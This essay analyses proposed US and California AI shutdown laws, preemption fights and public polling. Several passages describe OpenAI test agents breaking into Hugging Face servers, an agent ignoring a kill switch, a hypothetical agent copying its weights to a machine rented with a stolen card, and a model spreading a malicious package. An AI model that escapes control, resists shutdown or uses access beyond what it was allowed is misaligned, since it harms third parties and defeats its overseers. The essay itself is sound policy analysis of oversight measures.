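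Anthropic told Politico that the draft represents "sensible policies" it has advocated since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Amodei's November proposals went further, with mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use.

California's recommendations are the broadest. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to study measures that included the shutdown requirement he had vetoed in SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations,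 companies could no longer meet the law just by following plans they wrote themselves.

The Californian report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers. Its proposals would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's emergency power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

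### Whether the proposals would have covered the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in is a hard case for these proposals because it began inside a test and one of the models involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

| Law or proposal | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | Could officials have ordered a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, already in force | Probably not | No |
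| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Only if catastrophe was imminent |
| Senate draft | Unknown | Perhaps a release, but not a test |
| Anthropic's draft | Depends on what counts as a major incident | Probably not |
| California's recommendations | Very likely | Possibly, if OpenAI had refused to act |

In most cases, SB 53 requires a report only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act drops that condition but excludes anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical break-in would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

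An official could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking a structured test when they attacked. Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test would solve the problem. Developers could still provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without reporting every instance.

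The bill might cover unreleased models, although Broadband Breakfast reads its limit to systems offered to others as excluding them. That limit is part of the definition of a covered company, while a covered system is defined only by how much it cost to develop. OpenAI sells access to large models, so the bill might apply to its research models as well. Congress would do better to say so than to leave the question to a court.

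The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The Act's exclusion for tests applies only to a separate category of incident, about deception. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If that was a loss of control, the Act would have required a report by 8 July, a day before the first recorded action in the attack.

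OpenAI could have disputed this, because the bill doesn't define loss of control and staff still believed they could contain the agents. The report would also have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, not to Hugging Face. An official who read it could have asked OpenAI to keep the test closed, but the commerce secretary could have ordered that only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That finding would have been difficult to make given what was known at the time.

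California's recommendations fit the case best, because Newsom had asked for reporting rules that covered incidents like these hacks. Requiring independent testing throughout development might have helped more than any report, since an outside tester could have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the attack.

None of the emergency powers would have been quick enough to stop the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped it, and officials can't halt an attack when nobody knows its source. Officials could still have acted on the next test, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own research network.

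### What has to be switched off

When an agent goes wrong, Marlpit may have to stop much more than the copy that misbehaved. Other copies may be serving customers, running in a cloud company's data centre, or still in training. The agents may hold passwords or have scheduled tasks to start later. The AI Kill Switch Act names output, user access and the system as a whole, but not training or passwords. OpenAI's troubles in May began in training, so the department's rules would need to cover both training and passwords.

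The developer can switch off only the copies it controls. Suppose a Marlpit agent copies the model's weights to a machine rented with a stolen card. Marlpit halts its own two thousand copies within five minutes, but the copy on the rented machine keeps running. Marlpit can't log in to that machine and may not know it exists. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but emergency orders under the Act bind only the developer. Officials would have to find the machine and get the hosting company to turn it off, which could be impossible if the machine were abroad.

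Open-weight models raise the same problem without theft, because the developer has given the copies away. An agent can also leave working software behind. The malicious package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, and halting the model would not have removed it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres.

Off-switches can fail even when developers are running their own systems. Tom's Hardware reported an incident in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and someone had to stop it by hand. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to shut systems down, but it doesn't explicitly require a drill, and it provides for an inspection only after officials have given an order. California's version is better on this point because developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could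 shut them down.

A shutdown duty is most useful before a system escapes, and it depends on isolation and tight permissions to prevent an escape. It is still worth having, since OpenAI couldn't quickly halt every run of its test in July.

### Orders that turn out to be wrong

Officials may halt a model that is safe, or halt much more than they meant to. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, and access did not return until 1 July.

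The damage would grow as more organisations came to depend on the same model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and it would be more urgent for a hospital that used the model to schedule operations. Moving customers to an earlier version would protect many of them if that version didn't have the same fault.

The proposals differ in how they balance speed against protection from mistakes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The request doesn't suspend the order, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no end date for orders.

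The FRONTIER Act would limit a first order to 45 days and require the secretary to justify it at a hearing if the developer asks for one in time. Congress would get a copy within three days. But until the secretary issued a final order, courts could lift the first one only on constitutional grounds. A company that earned $20 million a day from the model could lose $900 million over the 45 days because of a mistaken order.

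Anthropic's draft avoids that by requiring a judge to rule first, but the drawback is delay. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, and a government lawyer might need longer than that to gather the evidence.

California's proposal is probably the best compromise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that a shutdown order would take effect at once, but that the developer could immediately ask a court to suspend it. Officials would need compelling evidence, and they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

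A government might also use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both reduce this risk by limiting the other ways a government could restrict a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the president would have to use the bill's procedure to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. Officials could still avoid that procedure by giving a different reason, such as export control.

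### Federal rules and state rules

People who agree that AI needs rules have disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, and a later attempt through a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

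In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. Trump's main concern is competition with China, and in September he described the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

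The administration also opposed a light state bill from its own party. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

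In Congress, the dispute began with the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how developers build models. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs both this draft and the FRONTIER Act, argued that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause America to fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

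In reply, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed their letter, calls three years "a lifetime in AI". In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

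The FRONTIER Act narrowed the freeze but removed its time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Act would probably also override California's 48-hour deadline and its provisions for licensed auditors. States might still be able to require a working off-switch, because shutdown is not among the subjects the Act bars them from regulating.

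The industry's best argument is that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, says that inconsistent duties burden small businesses most. His concern is reasonable where laws conflict, as in his example of online safety laws, which can require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it may keep. Frontier safety laws have less of this problem because they apply to a handful of rich companies, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

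Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That division is reasonable if the federal law is strong. Trahan's revision is safer because states could add protections if Congress failed to keep up.

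Safety groups mostly support the AI Kill Switch Act but are less enthusiastic about the FRONTIER Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the AI Kill Switch Act a "commonsense safeguard". His group was more guarded about the other bill in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, was more positive and called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

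Anthropic's draft would override some state laws too. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new capability threshold, which neither House bill would do.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse.

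The AI Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before January, and its chances improved when Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest House post. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules.

The FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He has not yet agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. In the Senate, Thune and Cruz will lose control of the agenda in January before anyone has published their draft. Anthropic's draft is still private and has no announced sponsor.

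A Democratic majority doesn't guarantee a federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Fiefia and Butler said in December that they did not expect a comprehensive law within a year.

California could act sooner. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably make the final decision on most of them.

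## Surveys of the public, experts and AI workers

Lawmakers who want a legal duty to keep these safeguards need voters to accept it, and surveys can indicate whether they do. Surveys also provide some evidence of which risks people would agree to allow, which matters to the moral case for the duty.

Surveys can't show whether a legal duty to keep safeguards would work. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of American adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 12% disagreed. Nobody yet knows how to prove a system safe. Many respondents also know little about AI. In March 2026, 53% of American adults said they knew just some or hardly anything about it, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

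### How many people want required safeguards

Quinnipiac University, which polls by calling random telephone numbers, asked a more direct question in September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The poll sampled 1,202 people and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to 최's Korean report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

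Gallup had asked a similar question in 2025, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll about whether to prioritize caution or competition with China. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is also a campaigning group.

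| Poll | Who answered, and when | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, via Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, via Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
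| Americans for Responsible Innovation, via The Hill | Republican voters, May 2026 | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or no testing | 71%, 17% and 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | Support or oppose required independent standards, even if development slows | 86% to 9% |

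The campaigning groups chose their questions with their campaigns in mind, and the AI Policy Institute polled people who had signed up to take surveys. Their results deserve less weight than Quinnipiac's or Gallup's but are broadly consistent with them.

People who support "safety standards" don't necessarily support safeguards against misaligned agents. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents, so some of the 86% may have had filters against misuse in mind. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC came closer to asking about loss of control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

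In the Gallup survey, 97% wanted AI safety to be subject to rules, but respondents were less united on who should write them. The government was chosen by 54%, while 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and some evidently chose both. Only 16% wanted each company to write its own, which is roughly what California's SB 53 allows. Independent experts were the most popular choice to test AI systems, at 72%, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. The public would therefore probably see a duty that included outside verification as more legitimate than one that relied on developers' own reports.

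Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI regulation than the disputes in Washington suggest. In the Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans preferred keeping safety rules over developing AI faster. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 9% thought it had done too much. Republican voters seem to want more regulation than the Trump administration does.

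Opinion on preemption is less settled. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to, but a third weren't sure. People who want the federal government to lead don't necessarily want it to block state laws, and a proposal to do that was the least popular one the AI Policy Institute tested.

### How wording changes the answer

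Mentioning slower development seems to make little difference to support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% of adults supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 11% opposed it, when the question mentioned no drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, and support was 91% among people who gave an opinion. The pollsters used different samples and asked about slightly different rules, so the two-point gap is not meaningful. But if the prospect of delay put many people off, Quinnipiac's figure would probably have been clearly lower.

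One likely reason is that many people don't see slower development as a drawback. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Support for safeguards might be lower if the question said they would delay something people want, such as new medical treatments. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research.

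Losing ground to China would also be harder to accept. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted safety rules even if development slowed. At least 59% must have given both answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted both to slow AI down and to develop it faster than China.

The Fox News question comes closer to forcing a choice, and about four in five voters chose caution. But the question didn't specify that a careful approach would let China take the lead, so voters could choose caution and still expect America to stay ahead. The polls are good evidence that Americans would accept slower development, but much weaker evidence that they would accept falling behind China.

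Survey answers can depend far more on the alternative offered than on the cost. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Quoted alone, the first result could overstate support for a ban.

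Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose. Only 14% wanted to keep the current pace, and 5% wanted to speed up, as Elbalad's *استطلاع* reports. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The two results can be compatible, because pausing for safety evaluations is a much smaller demand than stopping permanently.

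### Before and after the break-in

Most of the support for safety rules existed before July 2026. Gallup in 2025 and Quinnipiac in September 2026 worded their questions differently, but both mentioned slower development, and 9% of respondents in each poll took the opposing side.

Annenberg asked largely the same people twice whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share who said yes was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, a change small enough to be due to chance. The second round ended on 19 July, before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so it can't measure how people reacted. The same panel's opposition to new data centres nearby rose more, from 49% to 61%.

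Quinnipiac asked the same general question before and after the break-in. In March, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In September, 53% did. People may have become more worried about agents in particular without changing their view of AI in daily life, but these polls show no sign that the summer's incidents transformed public opinion.

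### Outside the United States

American results may not hold elsewhere, because concern about AI is especially common in the United States. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries in spring 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. The question concerned products in use, so the result provides little evidence of whether the British would support regulating a developer's internal tests.

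### The November elections

The exit-poll results that American broadcasters reported from the November 2026 congressional elections were mostly about data centres. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good.

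Lau and colleagues describe the NBC result as concerning "AI and data centers", and write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. That seems too strong if the mandate includes safeguards. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, none of which a working off-switch for agents would address.

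*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a very different result from the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who asked what drove people's votes and listed AI among other issues. AI came last, at 1%. Both results can be right, because a voter may care about data centres when asked about them and still vote mainly on prices. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. Support for safeguards is therefore broad, but a politician who opposes them may lose few votes over it.

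### What experts have said

In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society what developers of very advanced AI should do, and 51 replied. Their paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, reports that 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit their models.

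Such agreement is impressive, but the researchers chose whom to invite, and people who think the danger is exaggerated may have been less likely to be invited or to reply. The survey also asked what developers should do, not what the law should require, so an expert could agree with every item and still expect a statute to keep bad tests in use.

Pew came closer to the legal question in late 2024, when it surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States. It found that 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, compared with 58% of the public. The experts were much more divided about regulation in general than Schuett's respondents were about particular precautions. They answered well over a year before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed some of their minds.

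### The letter from AI workers

A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch on 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included Amodei.

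The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the letter requests the ability to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. It doesn't ask for a slowdown now or for a law requiring safeguards inside companies, so an AI worker could sign it and still oppose such a law.

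A count of signatures can't show what share of AI workers agree. If 10,000 people could have signed, 1,224 signatories would be about 12% of them. The other 88% might include people who disagreed, wanted something stronger or never saw the letter. Unlike a letter, a survey also records the people who disagree.

The number of employees who signed is harder to interpret because their employers were involved. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees therefore took less risk by signing than they would have by criticising their companies, and some may have signed to please their managers. The letter is still good evidence that many people who build these systems, including some of the most senior, think the world may need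 a way to slow AI development.

An anonymous survey of 300 randomly chosen AI workers could estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share who want the law to require their employer to be able to halt every agent it runs.
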